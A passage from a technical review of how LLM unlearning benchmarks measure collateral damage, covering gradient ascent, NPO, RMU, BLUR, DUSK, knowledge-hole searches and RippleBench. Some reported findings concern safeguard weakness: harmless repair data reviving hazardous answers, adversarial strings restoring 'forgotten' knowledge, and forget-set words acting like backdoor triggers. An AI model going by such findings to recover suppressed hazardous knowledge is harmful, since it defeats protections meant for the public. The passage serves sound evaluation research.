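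Size is only part of what spreads damage. If gradient ascent takes a small step of size $\eta$ on a forget question $f$, the error on another question $q$ changes by roughly

$$\Delta L_q \approx \eta\,\|g_f\|\,\|g_q\|\cos\theta,$$

where $g_f$ and $g_q$ are the two gradients and $\theta$ is the angle between them. A large $\|g_q\|$ makes $q$ sensitive, but its error rises only if the gradients point in similar directions. The norms may also have grown because the answers were already going wrong, as gradients tend to grow with error.

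### Why shared form spreads damage

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, compared forgotten TOFU questions that ask for an author's full name with full-name questions about other authors and with different questions about the same authors. In models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB, the full-name questions about other authors were much closer to the forgotten ones than the different questions about the same authors were, both in the direction of their gradients and in the model's internal activity.

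They also measured similarity of form without comparing characters. One measure compares the sequence of parts of speech, and another counts the pieces that two grammatical trees share.

| Similarity to the forgotten questions | Same form, other authors | Same authors, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Parts of speech | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Grammatical trees | 0.50 | 0.15 |

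The Levenshtein figures are averages over whole sets, so 0.45 is not comparable with Chang and Lee's threshold of 0.75 for masked questions.

Their explanation starts with TOFU's templated answers. Many begin with words such as "The full name of the author is", and only the name that follows needs to be forgotten. Yoon, Hong and colleagues tracked the model's error on the template words and the names separately, and found that unlearning suppressed the template more. Every such example trains the model against the same opening words, but only a few contain any given name. When the researchers supplied the opening words, the unlearned model completed the forgotten name about 90 percent of the time. Answers about retained authors need those opening words too, which would explain why unlearning makes those answers worse.

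If this is right, varying the form of the forget questions should reduce the collateral damage. GPT-4o rewrote the questions in many styles ("Back in 1952, a future literary voice emerged in Tokyo"), while the answers stayed the same. The rewriting lowered their similarity to the full-name questions about other authors from 0.45 to 0.22. With the rewritten questions, ROUGE after unlearning rose from 0.10 to 0.41 on the retain set, from 0.26 to 0.43 on real authors, and from 0.84 to 0.86 on world facts.

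This is better causal evidence than the gradient norms, since the researchers changed the form of the questions but kept the facts the same. However, the varied questions also needed fewer unlearning steps, and fewer steps do less damage whatever the cause, so the change in form may not explain the whole difference. A retain score of 0.41 is still very low for a model that had memorised the answers.

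### Choosing retain data

Chang and Lee then added a retain term to each method, either ordinary training on the correct answers, as in gradient difference, or KL regularisation. They used each neighbour set in turn as training data for this term and tested on all three, again tuning forgetting to the same range. The table gives the percentage of utility lost, averaged over the four methods.

| Retain term | Retain data | Entity neighbours | Domain neighbours | Same form |
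|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 58 | 57 | 66 |
| Ordinary training | Entity | 50 | 50 | 61 |
| Ordinary training | Domain | 57 | 55 | 62 |
| Ordinary training | Same form | 54 | 50 | 47 |
| KL | Entity | 60 | 62 | 67 |
| KL | Domain | 59 | 62 | 64 |
| KL | Same form | 54 | 54 | 58 |

As expected, same-form data protected same-form questions best. With KL regularisation, it also protected linked people better than training on linked people did, and the two subject-based sets did no better than using no retain data. With ordinary training, the entity set beat same-form data by about 4 points on questions about linked people and tied with it on the domain neighbours.

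Same-form data barely helped when Chang and Lee combined NPO with ordinary training on it, an exception hidden by the averages. The same-form score was 0.374, against 0.370 with no retain data and 0.409 with domain data. Even the best result in the table was a 47 percent loss, so the choice of retain data did not make any of these methods targeted.

Still, it is fairly clear that retain data should match the forget questions in form as well as subject. Same-form questions are also easy to produce, because a developer can fill templates with unrelated names without working out who is connected to whom.

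The result also makes earlier evidence for subject neighbours harder to interpret. Choi and colleagues wrote their neighbour questions by much the same process as their forget questions, so the two sets probably had similar forms as well as related subjects. When Li and colleagues replaced neighbour questions with Wikipedia text, they changed both subject and form. Some of the benefit of neighbour questions in both studies may have come from the question format.

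Another approach is to measure nearness in the model's internal space. *What Should LLMs Forget* draws retain examples more often the closer they lie to the forget set in that space. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to do so by proving that, in linear regression, gradient ascent departs most from the retrained reference on examples whose representations align with the forgotten one. The proof doesn't require the examples to share a topic. If questions of the same form lie close together in a language model's internal space, as they did in the TOFU experiments, this sampling should pick them up without anyone having to define form.

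### Beyond templated questions

All of this evidence comes from unlearning short questions and answers, many with repeated wording. Free text may have no dominant template for the training to suppress. Chang and Lee did not test hazardous or copyrighted material, and their models had only 7 and 8 billion parameters.

WMDP suggests that subject can matter more in that setting. After RMU training on research papers, virology scores fell far more than scores in most MMLU subjects, although all use the same question format. Surface features may still play some part, because *PreUnlearn* found that comparing the vocabulary and length of Wikipedia passages helped predict collateral damage, but neither feature is the same as sentence form.

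The concern has more support for question-and-answer data. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that models made many errors on the forget questions used in unlearning, but far fewer on differently phrased questions about the same claims. On retained claims, performance fell most on fill-in-the-blank questions and least on multiple-choice ones, so a multiple-choice neighbour set could understate the harm.

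Few studies have directly replicated Chang and Lee's. Bushipaka and colleagues tried to match the form of their neighbour questions to the forget set but reached an average similarity of only 40 percent, and they say they could not build a full syntactic set. Peleg and colleagues did build one, and five of the six methods they tested lowered accuracy on questions that had the same form but were about unrelated things.

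## BLUR: when one question draws on both forgotten and retained knowledge

Testers label every question either "forget" or "retain", whether they choose neighbours by subject or by sentence form. But users may ask about a removed author and a retained one in the same message, and documents also mix the two kinds of knowledge.

### Two questions in one prompt

In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) looked at 72 unlearning papers from that year and found that 82 percent tested forget and retain questions separately. A method can do well on such tests just by telling the two kinds of question apart. To demonstrate this, they left the model unchanged and added a filter that searches each TOFU question and answer for the name of a forgotten author and, if it finds one, replaces the reply with a refusal. The filter blocked at least 99.7 percent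 of the forget questions and did not alter the answers about retained authors, real authors and world facts.

They then joined pairs of TOFU questions. One prompt combines a question about the name of the author born in Astana, Kazakhstan, on 7 February 1952 with one about the full name of the author born in Accra, Ghana, on 17 July 1953. The answers are Nikolai Abilov, whom the model had to forget, and Adwoa Ampomah, whom it had to remember. The table summarises three replies. The ECO method trains a classifier to recognise forget questions and corrupts them before they reach the model.

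| | First question (Abilov) | Second question (Ampomah) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | Gives no name and invents a genre | Correct |
| Preference optimization | Refuses | Refuses |
| ECO | Correct, so it reveals the name | Correct |

An ideal answer names Ampomah and reveals nothing the model learned about Abilov. The retrained reference meets both conditions, but it also falsely says that the first author is known for historical fiction. A user would probably prefer a reply that says the model doesn't know the first author and then names Ampomah. That reply would not match the retrained reference, and Thaker and colleagues leave open whether refusing is better than making something up. The filter would fail under either standard, because if the model's reply named both authors, the filter would find Abilov's name and replace the whole reply, including the part about Ampomah.

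With the 10 percent forget set, pairing the questions sharply lowered the retain ROUGE of preference optimization and ECO. Both tended to refuse the whole prompt, although ECO answered both questions in the example above. Gradient ascent's scores hardly changed, but its overall F1 score was lower than the other two methods' scores on retain questions alone. These scores cover only the retained half of each reply, so ECO's reply in the table would score well even though it names Abilov.

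In *SEPS*, Jeung, Yoon and No (2025) put a forget question and a retain question in the same prompt and score both answers. They subtract the forget score from the retain score, average over both orders of the questions, and count negative results as zero. A model that answers both questions or refuses both therefore scores about zero. On TOFU's 1 percent forget set, ten methods scored between 0.02 and 0.28. One of them, which trains the model towards uniformly random predictions on forget questions, scored only 0.04, although it had scored 0.97 for forgetting and 0.72 for utility on single questions.

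Training on mixed prompts raised the scores, and the improvement held for prompts with up to eight questions. However, models trained to refuse forget questions often failed the second of two *retain* questions, so some of the loss on paired prompts may come from asking two questions at once, whatever they are about.

### BLUR's combined questions

In *BLUR*, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) extend the paired test to four benchmarks. For TOFU, they join 400 forget questions to questions about retained authors. For Who's Harry Potter, in which a model has to forget the Harry Potter books, they join 200 questions about the series to questions about ten other fiction series. They rewrite WMDP's biology and chemistry questions without the answer options and pair them with questions on seven college subjects, such as astronomy and sociology. For RWKU, they pair 1,702 questions about famous people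 with questions on unrelated subjects, such as car brands.

The table gives ROUGE-L recall on the retain question, first when asked alone and then when it follows a forget question.

| | Harry Potter | WMDP | RWKU | TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.31 → 0.14 | 0.23 → 0.06 | 0.25 → 0.09 | 0.32 → 0.31 |
| Gradient ascent with KL | 0.30 → 0.15 | 0.29 → 0.08 | 0.26 → 0.09 | 0.59 → 0.38 |
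| NPO | 0.30 → 0.15 | 0.19 → 0.06 | 0.19 → 0.05 | 0.52 → 0.30 |
| NPO with KL | 0.30 → 0.14 | 0.20 → 0.03 | 0.21 → 0.06 | 0.57 → 0.36 |
| SCRUB | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.33 → 0.10 | 0.33 → 0.11 | 0.48 → 0.28 |

Scores fell by half or more on every benchmark except TOFU, but the ranking of the methods changed little. It stayed the same on RWKU, and only the bottom three methods changed places on WMDP. On Harry Potter, NPO rose from third to first, swapping places with gradient ascent, but less than 0.01 separated the top three in both tests. The clearest shift was on TOFU, where gradient ascent rose from last to third because it lost 5 percent of its score while the other methods lost 34 to 43 percent.

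Hu and colleagues conclude that simple methods such as gradient ascent often match or beat newer ones. The TOFU result only weakly supports this. After gradient ascent, the unlearned model's answers to single retain questions had a perplexity of 163 under the original model, which suggests near-gibberish, while its answers to combined prompts had a perplexity of 3.7. Unlearning used single questions, so it may have damaged the model's handling of numbered pairs less. BLUR also doesn't score the forgotten half of combined prompts, so it can't show whether the model distinguished between the two authors or answered both questions.

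The size of the drops is also uncertain, because BLUR compares every reply with the original model's answer to the retain question alone and gives no score for the original model on combined prompts. In one example, a question about norovirus is followed by one about Euler's theorem. The original model explained the theorem in quite different words when it came second, so it too would have lost points. The unlearned model did much worse on the combined prompt, producing only a string of symbols, although it gave a garbled but recognisable statement of the theorem when asked about it alone.

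A second part of BLUR puts words from the forget set among the wrong options of MMLU questions. Thaker and colleagues had earlier replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2" and reported a 28 percent drop in accuracy for RMU, while the original model generally improved. BLUR drew its words from a longer list, and RMU's accuracy fell from 61 to 50 percent, while accuracy for gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB changed by at most 2 points. In a similar test by Ling and colleagues, RMU lost only 4 points. The weakness seems to be specific to methods that alter activations, and its size depends heavily on the set-up.

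Taken alone, each question in these tests concerns either forgotten or retained knowledge. Hu and colleagues also wrote 50 questions that need both and can't be split, such as how the One Ring and the Elder Wand reflect the corrupting influence of power. The Ring comes from *The Lord of the Rings*, which the model should remember, and the wand comes from Harry Potter, which it should forget. An LLM judge gave each answer two scores from 1 to 5, one for revealing nothing about Harry Potter and one for giving correct information about *The Lord of the Rings*. Most answers got full marks for forgetting, but more than 80 percent scored below 3 for retention. After gradient ascent, one model only repeated the question.

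These scores have no baseline either, and the original Llama-2-7B wrongly wrote that the Ring is not a physical object. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal answer is unclear. A model could describe the Ring and answer "I don't know" about the wand, but it could not make the comparison the user asked for.

### Facts that appear in several documents

A model may have to forget a New York Times report about an earthquake that Wikipedia also covers. In *DUSK*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) argue that the model should lose the report's wording but keep the facts, because a model retrained without the report would still learn them from Wikipedia. The model should lose only $K_f\setminus K_r$, where $K_f$ is the knowledge in the forget documents and $K_r$ is the knowledge in the retain documents.

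DUSK describes 120 invented professors in five documents, each written in a different style, such as an interview or a career timeline. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and each document also describes 12 professors who appear nowhere else. Llama-3-8B is trained on all five documents and must then unlearn one. The table gives ROUGE-L scores for the professors and an average score on six standard tests of general ability. The task vectors method trains a copy of the model on the forget data and subtracts the resulting weight changes from the original.

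| | Only in the forgotten document | In all five documents | Only in a retained document | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Retrained reference | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |
| Task vectors | 35.3 | 62.4 | 69.1 | 40.3 |

All nine methods tested removed about a quarter or more of the shared knowledge, while general ability fell by less than 5 points. Jeung and colleagues ran each method until the model's score on facts found only in retained documents dropped below 70. This guaranteed some loss of those facts, so comparing them with the shared facts is more informative. Relative to the retrained reference, eight of the nine methods removed a larger proportion of the shared facts than of the retained-only facts. The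 model had seen the shared facts in five versions, which should have made them harder to lose. The most likely explanation is that the forgotten document also contains them, so unlearning trained the model against them directly.

Shared facts can also spoil the forget test. Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Clarity*, examined MUSE, a benchmark for removing news articles or books. Their system, LUCID, works in three steps:

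1. It extracts facts from the forget and retain texts and builds a knowledge graph for each.
2. It deletes from the forget graph every fact that also appears in the retain graph, with the same two entities and the same relation.
3. It has a language model write about four questions for each remaining fact.

The second step removed 32 percent of the facts for news and 34 percent for books. A model can acceptably retain these facts after unlearning, but a test that includes them counts each correct answer as a failure to forget. On news, after gradient ascent with KL regularisation, the share of forget questions on which the model's answer contained the full reference wording fell from 10.5 to 5.3 percent once LUCID had removed the shared facts. Jiang and colleagues' results therefore suggest that including shared facts makes unlearning look less effective, although they write that it leads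 testers to overestimate how well unlearning works.

LUCID only approximately separates the knowledge to be forgotten from the knowledge to be retained. In a manual check, 76 percent of the facts it extracted from news and 61 percent of those from books were accurate. Exact matching also misses a shared fact if the two graphs label the relation differently. Jiang and colleagues leave tests of retained knowledge to future work. The facts LUCID deletes would make a demanding neighbour set for such tests, because DUSK suggests that these facts are especially vulnerable to unlearning.

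### Several facts in one passage

Even when it is clear whether each fact should be forgotten or retained, the way a model learned the facts can link them. For example, the same biography may include a person's address, which the model should forget, and their career, which it should retain. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, trained models on different arrangements of the same 862 facts about 100 invented people. They then tried to remove either 100 facts chosen at random or everything about ten people.

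They increased the strength of unlearning step by step and plotted the retain score against the forget score, each as a share of its starting value. The area under this curve is 1 if the model loses only the target facts, and 0.5 if it loses the target facts and the facts it should retain at the same rate. The table gives the areas for gradient ascent.

| Training text | Removed | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
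|---|---|---|---|
| One fact per text | Random facts | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| One passage per person | Random facts | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| One passage per person, one fact per sentence | Random facts | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| One passage per person | Everything about ten people | 0.56 | 0.55 |

When the models had learned the facts in ordinary passages, unlearning was not selective at all. Giving each fact its own sentence restored most of the selectivity in Llama-2 and some of it in Gemma-2. Removing every fact about certain people also worked better than removing scattered facts.

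Unlike in DUSK, the unlearning texts described only the facts to be removed, so unlearning did not directly train the model against the retained facts. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model stores facts from one passage closely connected to each other, perhaps all attached to the person's name. Training on retain data did not reliably solve the problem. When gradient difference removed individual answers about TOFU authors, the area was 0.64 for facts learned separately and 0.47 for facts learned in passages.

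All these models learned the facts in fine-tuning, and the effect may differ for facts learned in pretraining. If it carries over, unlearning could damage the answers to two questions by very different amounts, even when both are equally close to the target in subject. The damage would depend on which facts shared a passage in the training data, which the tester usually can't see.

### Questions without an agreed answer

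A developer could reply that some overlap questions have no correct answer until the person requesting removal specifies one. Hu and colleagues ask whether a model that has unlearned bioweapons should still say if Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. Botox is botulinum toxin, which can also be a weapon, so the question is difficult in the same way as the disputed virology questions in WMDP. Thaker and colleagues make a similar objection to RWKU, whose forget and neighbour questions may overlap. Wu and colleagues note that some celebrities may want a model to forget family details from their Wikipedia pages, while others may want it to keep them.

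This reply is right about Botox, but it doesn't excuse the failures on paired prompts, where each question already had an agreed answer on its own. In DUSK, the retrained reference also determines what the model should keep, provided the request is to remove a document. For example, facts printed elsewhere can stay when a publisher wants an article removed. But if a professor wants her email address removed, the model has to lose it even if all five documents contain it, and a perfect score on shared knowledge would mean the removal had failed.

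The person making the request therefore has to say whether the request covers a text or a fact. For facts, examples near the boundary of the request would help. Peleg and colleagues use closely spaced retain questions to define where the target ends.

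## Knowledge holes: searching for damage that fixed exams miss

The tests described so far use questions that researchers chose without seeing how the unlearned model behaved. A fixed list misses any damage that falls between its questions. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, therefore trained a second model to look for questions that an unlearned model fails. They call such a question a *knowledge hole* if it meets four conditions:

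1. It is a valid, well-formed question.
2. The original model answers it well.
3. The unlearned model answers it badly.
4. The forget set does not contain the answer.

The first condition prevents the search from counting nonsense as a success. The last is meant to separate collateral damage from the intended forgetting.

### Two ways of finding questions

Ko and colleagues tested four methods. For RMU they used the published Zephyr-7B model from the WMDP work. The other three, which they applied to Mistral-7B-Instruct, were LLMU, gradient ascent with KL regularisation, and NPO with ordinary training on retain data. For these three, the forget set was 50 harmful examples about subjects such as drugs and weapons, and the retain data used in training was TruthfulQA. They continued each run until the model gave no helpful answer to any of the 50 harmful prompts.

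To write the *adjacent* questions, a language model picked out keywords in each forget text and wrote a harmless question about each keyword. Instructions for a pipe bomb, for example, led to a question about the uses of potassium nitrate in agriculture. This step did not use an unlearned model.

The *searched* questions (Ko and colleagues call them latent) come from reinforcement learning. A Llama-2-7B model receives a seed question and writes a new one, the unlearned model answers it, and a judge model scores the pair. For question $q$ and reply $r$ the score is

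$$J(q,r)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } q \text{ is not a valid question}\\ 10 & \text{if } q \text{ is valid and } r \text{ is gibberish}\\ c(q,r) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $c$ runs from 0 to 9 and is higher for worse replies. The question writer also earns a bonus for questions that differ from its earlier ones in wording and meaning. Half of the idea lies in the seeds, which mix adjacent questions with questions based on the retain data, so that the search can move away from the forgotten subject. Ko and colleagues collected every question that scored 10 at any point in training.

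GPT-4o mini then removed invalid questions and any question that a forget text could help answer. A further step removed near-duplicates from the searched questions and cut that set to a size at which it was about as varied as the adjacent set.

| Questions left | RMU | LLMU | Gradient ascent with KL | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent, as written | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Adjacent, after filtering | 105 | 161 | 161 | 161 |
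| Searched, as collected | 1,627 | 1,837 | 1,938 | 1,334 |
| Searched, after filtering | 359 | 1,640 | 1,678 | 1,119 |
| Searched, after removing similar ones | 75 | 350 | 350 | 300 |

The filter removed far more of RMU's questions because RMU's forget texts are biomedical papers, which contain a lot of harmless biology. Excluding questions about this biology understates the damage. For example, if one of the papers explains what COVID-19 is, a question about that cannot count as a hole, although most people would want the model to answer it.

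The filter is too lenient in two other respects. Ko and colleagues sampled 200 papers from the biology collection, but RMU's designers trained the published model without reference to that sample. If the filter checked only the sampled papers, some of the remaining questions may have answers in other papers that RMU did train on. The filter also doesn't check whether the original model answered well. The searched questions for the three Mistral methods included some that don't suit a language model, such as "What's the one thing that makes you feel the most alive?", and the original model averaged only about 6 out of 10 on the searched questions.

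### What the searches found

GPT-4o mini scored the answers from 1 to 10. A score of 1 usually means an incomplete reply or gibberish.

| Before → after unlearning | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench | Adjacent questions | Searched questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 58.5 → 57.4 | 7.26 → 6.96 | 7.85 → 4.50 | 7.75 → 1.04 |
| LLMU | 53.5 → 51.2 | 6.70 → 5.08 | 7.26 → 3.45 | 5.88 → 1.13 |
| Gradient ascent with KL | 53.5 → 51.6 | 6.70 → 5.49 | 7.26 → 2.26 | 6.10 → 1.13 |
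| NPO | 53.5 → 53.6 | 6.70 → 6.04 | 7.26 → 3.66 | 6.22 → 1.19 |

The RMU model produced a string of disconnected words and brackets when asked how virology relates to fields such as medicine and biochemistry. It did the same when asked about the limits of the World Health Organization's influenza surveillance. The model trained using gradient ascent with KL regularisation repeated the word "here" when asked how to tell if a mushroom is edible. The NPO model began a sentence about how to catch a butterfly and then wrote "1. P" over and over.

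The subjects of these failures differ by method. For the three Mistral methods, the questions produced by the search cover cooking, folklore, entertainment and history. For RMU, nearly all are about viruses, vaccines and diagnostics, even though 800 of the seeds came from ordinary Wikipedia articles. This fits the MMLU results, where RMU's losses were mostly in subjects near the target. But it is weak evidence that RMU left everything else intact, because the search is rewarded for finding failures and can stay on a subject where they are easy to find.

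The claim that standard tests miss the damage is also strongest for RMU. MT-Bench scores fell by 24 percent after LLMU, 18 percent after gradient ascent with KL and 10 percent after NPO, so a tester using MT-Bench would have known something was wrong.

Some of the damage may come from training until no harmful answers remain. Ko and colleagues also tested LLMU at earlier points in the run. At step 600, two of the 50 harmful prompts still got a helpful answer, and the adjacent score was 7.01, close to the original 7.26. Over the last 140 steps, to step 740, those two answers disappeared and the adjacent score fell to 3.45.

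The results also vary a lot between runs. In a version of LLMU that trained all the weights, with three random seeds and three sets of answers per model, the adjacent score fell from 7.33 to 5.24, with a standard deviation of 2.05. Three judge models gave similar averages, so the choice of judge matters little. Ko and colleagues report that the fall is statistically significant, with $p$ around 0.016. A test gives that value if it treats the nine sets of answers as independent, but they come from only three unlearned models, so this experiment is weaker evidence than a $p$-value of 0.016 would normally be.

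### What a 98.7 percent failure rate means

After RMU, 74 of the 75 questions found by the search (98.7 percent) got the lowest score. This figure appears in the paper's abstract, but it doesn't measure how much the model has lost. Each question was selected because the RMU model had already answered it with gibberish, and asking again mostly confirms this. If only one harmless question in ten thousand produced gibberish, a search that found 75 of them would still give a failure rate near 100 percent.

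The result shows that holes exist and are repeatable, but not how common they are. The searched sets also can't be used to rank the methods, because each set was selected against a different model. The difference between 98.7 percent for RMU and 82.3 percent for NPO may only mean that NPO's failures were less repeatable. The search even found questions on which the LLMU model averaged 1.71 at step 400, when its adjacent score was still 7.16. A useful control would be to run the same search on the original model, to see how many failures it can find in a model that has unlearned nothing.

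Engineers who test aircraft and self-driving cars separate finding a failure from estimating the probability of failure, and *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes different methods for each. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the success rate of attacks on a chatbot is meaningful only as an estimate for a defined population of prompts.

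To estimate how common holes are, a tester would first have to define a population of questions, such as the harmless biology questions that students ask a chatbot. The tester would draw questions from it at random, without looking at the unlearned model, and keep those the original model answers well. The tester would then count how many of these the unlearned model fails. If it failed 40 of 400, the estimate would be 10 percent, give or take 3 points. If it failed none of the 400, the true rate would probably be below 0.75 percent.

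Random sampling is inefficient when failures are rare. *Importance sampling* lets a tester search where failures are likely and then correct for having done so:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[x_i\text{ fails}]\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

Here $p(x_i)$ is the probability of question $x_i$ in the population, and $q(x_i)$ is the probability that the search produces it. A question that the search produces a hundred times more often than it occurs in the population gets a weight of one hundredth. The calculation needs the questions that passed as well as those that failed, but Ko and colleagues kept only the failures. Their question writer also changed throughout training, and so did $q$.

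The adjacent questions are better evidence of how common the damage is, because nobody selected them for failure. After RMU, 48 of the 105 (46 percent) got the lowest score. With simple random sampling the margin of error would be about 10 points, but it is probably wider here because several questions can come from the same paper. The instructions asked for terms on the border between general biology and expert virology, so the 46 percent applies only to borderline questions that survived the filter. The rate for biology as a whole is likely to be lower. On the 161 questions for the other methods, the share with the lowest score was 32 percent for NPO, 39 percent for LLMU and 75 percent for gradient ascent with KL. These three figures are comparable because the questions and the original model were the same.

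Other automated searches look for side effects without rewarding failure. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) compare two models' free-form answers to the same prompts, generate descriptions of how they differ, and test each description statistically. They report that the method finds no differences where there are none. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) describes a tool for detecting side effects without access to the data used to change the model, and reports up to 95 percent accuracy in tests that include WMDP unlearning.

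### Multiple choice and open answers

MMLU is multiple-choice, but the adjacent and searched questions require the model to write a paragraph. Ko and colleagues suggest that multiple-choice tests may therefore overestimate how much knowledge survives unlearning.

This could happen because a longer answer gives the model more chances to go wrong. Suppose an unlearned model has a 1 percent chance of going wrong at each token and never recovers. It would complete a one-letter answer without going wrong 99 percent of the time, but a 200-token answer only 13 percent of the time.

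Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, found a more specific cause when they used twelve methods to remove WMDP biology from Llama-3-8B. One method, NPO, pushed the scores for the letters A to D to similarly low values, while meaningless tokens scored much higher. A multiple-choice test misses this because it compares only the four letters. On one question about RNA viruses, the NPO model chose the wrong letter, as a model that had merely forgotten the fact might. When it had to write an answer, it repeated "@nate".

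Fan and colleagues report that, on harmless tasks, NPO kept about as much multiple-choice ability as RMU but did much worse at following written instructions and working through mathematics problems. RMU largely kept both of these abilities. The test format therefore matters more for some methods than for others, although the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because the open tasks cover different subjects from the multiple-choice ones. Multiple-choice tests also detected some of the damage, since elsewhere in the paper MMLU accuracy is 46 percent after NPO and 60 percent after RMU.

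Question format cannot explain most of RMU's gap in the study by Ko and colleagues. MT-Bench is also open-ended, yet RMU lost only 0.3 points on it. MMLU's virology questions are multiple choice, and RMU reduced accuracy on them nearly to chance. In both formats, the damage was visible on questions about viruses but not on questions about other topics.

In a further check, Ling and colleagues had models write out the text of the right option for MMLU questions, and used ROUGE-L to compare each answer with the original model's. RMU scored 49 when one wrong option contained a term from the forget set, but 28 when a WMDP question came before the MMLU question. The model had to write its answer in both cases, so the difference is more likely due to the hazardous text in the prompt than to the answer format.

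Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) explain this in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* by proposing that unlearning teaches the model to treat words from the forget set like the trigger of a backdoor attack, a planted cue that makes a model misbehave. On this account, such a word in a harmless question shifts the model's internal activity towards the disrupted state that unlearning created. When they repeated the test in which "SARS-CoV-2" replaces one wrong MMLU option, accuracy fell by 19 percent for RMU and by 43 percent on average for six preference-based methods, including versions of NPO. Hu and colleagues had found almost no loss for NPO in their version of the test.

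If the explanation is right, an open question about vaccines is especially hard for an RMU model because the question contains trigger words and a good answer would add more. Many holes would also be facts the model still has but cannot express, as in the chlorophyll example.

The format also affects whether forgetting looks successful. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, put an adversarial string in front of WMDP questions. The string nearly restored the original accuracy when they scored the most probable letter, but helped little when the model had to generate text. They recommend testing open-ended writing as well as multiple choice. For collateral damage, the cleanest comparison would be to rewrite the 105 adjacent questions as multiple choice and give the same unlearned model both versions.

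### Attempts to repair the holes

An obvious remedy is to add the failures to the training data. Ko and colleagues tried this in two ways with LLMU.

In the one-shot repair, they trained the unlearned model on the adjacent and searched questions it had failed, using either ordinary training on good answers or KL regularisation. Then they ran the search again.

| | Harmful prompts answered | Adjacent questions | Searched questions used in repair | Newly searched questions |
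|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 0% | 3.45 | | 1.13 |
| Ordinary training | 10% | 7.49 | 5.00 | 1.46 |
| KL regularisation | 90% | 7.23 | 5.85 | 2.25 |

Both versions restored the adjacent answers to about their original quality, but with KL regularisation the model again gave helpful answers to 45 of the 50 harmful prompts. The repair data contained only harmless questions, so it cannot have taught the model much about weapons or drugs. LLMU had evidently suppressed that knowledge without removing it. Ordinary training revived fewer harmful answers, but 66 percent of the replies to questions found by the new search still got the lowest score.

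To repair the model iteratively, the researchers put the failures into the retain data and ran the unlearning again from the start. The new retain set had 817 questions, the same number as the old one: 600 found by the search, 100 adjacent and 117 from TruthfulQA. They repeated the cycle three times and ended each round when no harmful prompt got a helpful answer. Scores on the search questions used in the first round rose only from 1.11 to 2.25, although the model was now training on them. Each new search found new failures, with average scores between 1.06 and 1.14.

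Scores on the adjacent questions were less consistent, going from 3.45 to 6.15 in the first round, then to 2.45 in the second and 4.66 in the third. Memorisation alone doesn't explain the first-round gain, because the published averages imply that the 61 adjacent questions left out of training rose from about 3.5 to 6.2, as much as the 100 that were included. But the score fell below its starting point in the second round, with the same 100 questions in training. LLMU varied so much between random seeds that neither the rise nor the fall can be safely attributed to the repair.

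Ko and colleagues conclude that developers should predict which harmless knowledge is at risk and protect it before unlearning, as PreUnlearn aims to do. In *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models*, You, Chen and colleagues (2026) change the unlearning method instead. They study models that take images as well as text, and look for damage linked to the form of an answer. From each harmful answer in the forget set they extract a harmless pattern, such as a list of steps or the phrase "fill A with B", and build a question around it on a subject like cooking or gardening. They did not choose questions because the model failed them, so the average scores describe the whole set.

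In LLaVA-1.5-7B, RMU reduced the quality of answers to these questions from 7.17 to 1.47 out of 10, while the score on MM-Vet, a general test of image understanding, rose slightly from 23.8 to 25.3. Harmless answers about gardening got worse because they were organised like harmful ones. Chang and Lee found a similar effect for questions of the same form.

Their repair, called SPAR, finds the directions in the model's internal activity that many tokens share and protects them from the forget loss, on the theory that these directions carry grammar and structure. It also trains the model on the forget answers with the content words masked. On LLaVA this restored the quality score to 7.07, and none of the harmful prompts succeeded. The test is rather favourable to SPAR, because the test's patterns come from the same forget answers that SPAR trains on with masking.

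On the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B, SPAR kept answer quality at 7.16, but the share of harmful prompts that succeeded rose from 17 percent before unlearning to 80 percent after. You et al. think the method wrongly treated the model's refusal behaviour as a general language pattern and shielded it from the forget loss. They also think the method's training then made the model better at getting around its own safeguards.

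## RippleBench: accuracy as a continuous function of distance

Ko and colleagues wrote their adjacent questions without looking at an unlearned model, but after filtering they had only 105 to 161 per method, all close to the forget set. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, December 2025, since revised) has hundreds of thousands of automatically generated questions at about a thousand distances from the removed knowledge. A tester can therefore plot the loss of accuracy against distance as a curve instead of comparing a few tiers.

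### The ripple-effect function

Let $\theta$ be the original model and $\theta'$ the unlearned one. $U(\theta,c)$ is a score for concept $c$, such as the share of questions about it that the model answers correctly. The *knowledge-delta* is the drop in that score:

$$\Delta_U(\theta,\theta')(c)=U(\theta,c)-U(\theta',c).$$

The *semantic distance* $d(c,c')$ can be any non-negative measure of how unrelated two concepts are. It doesn't have to be symmetric. For example, the article closest to one about an obscure virus may be the influenza article, while the articles closest to the influenza article are about influenza strains.

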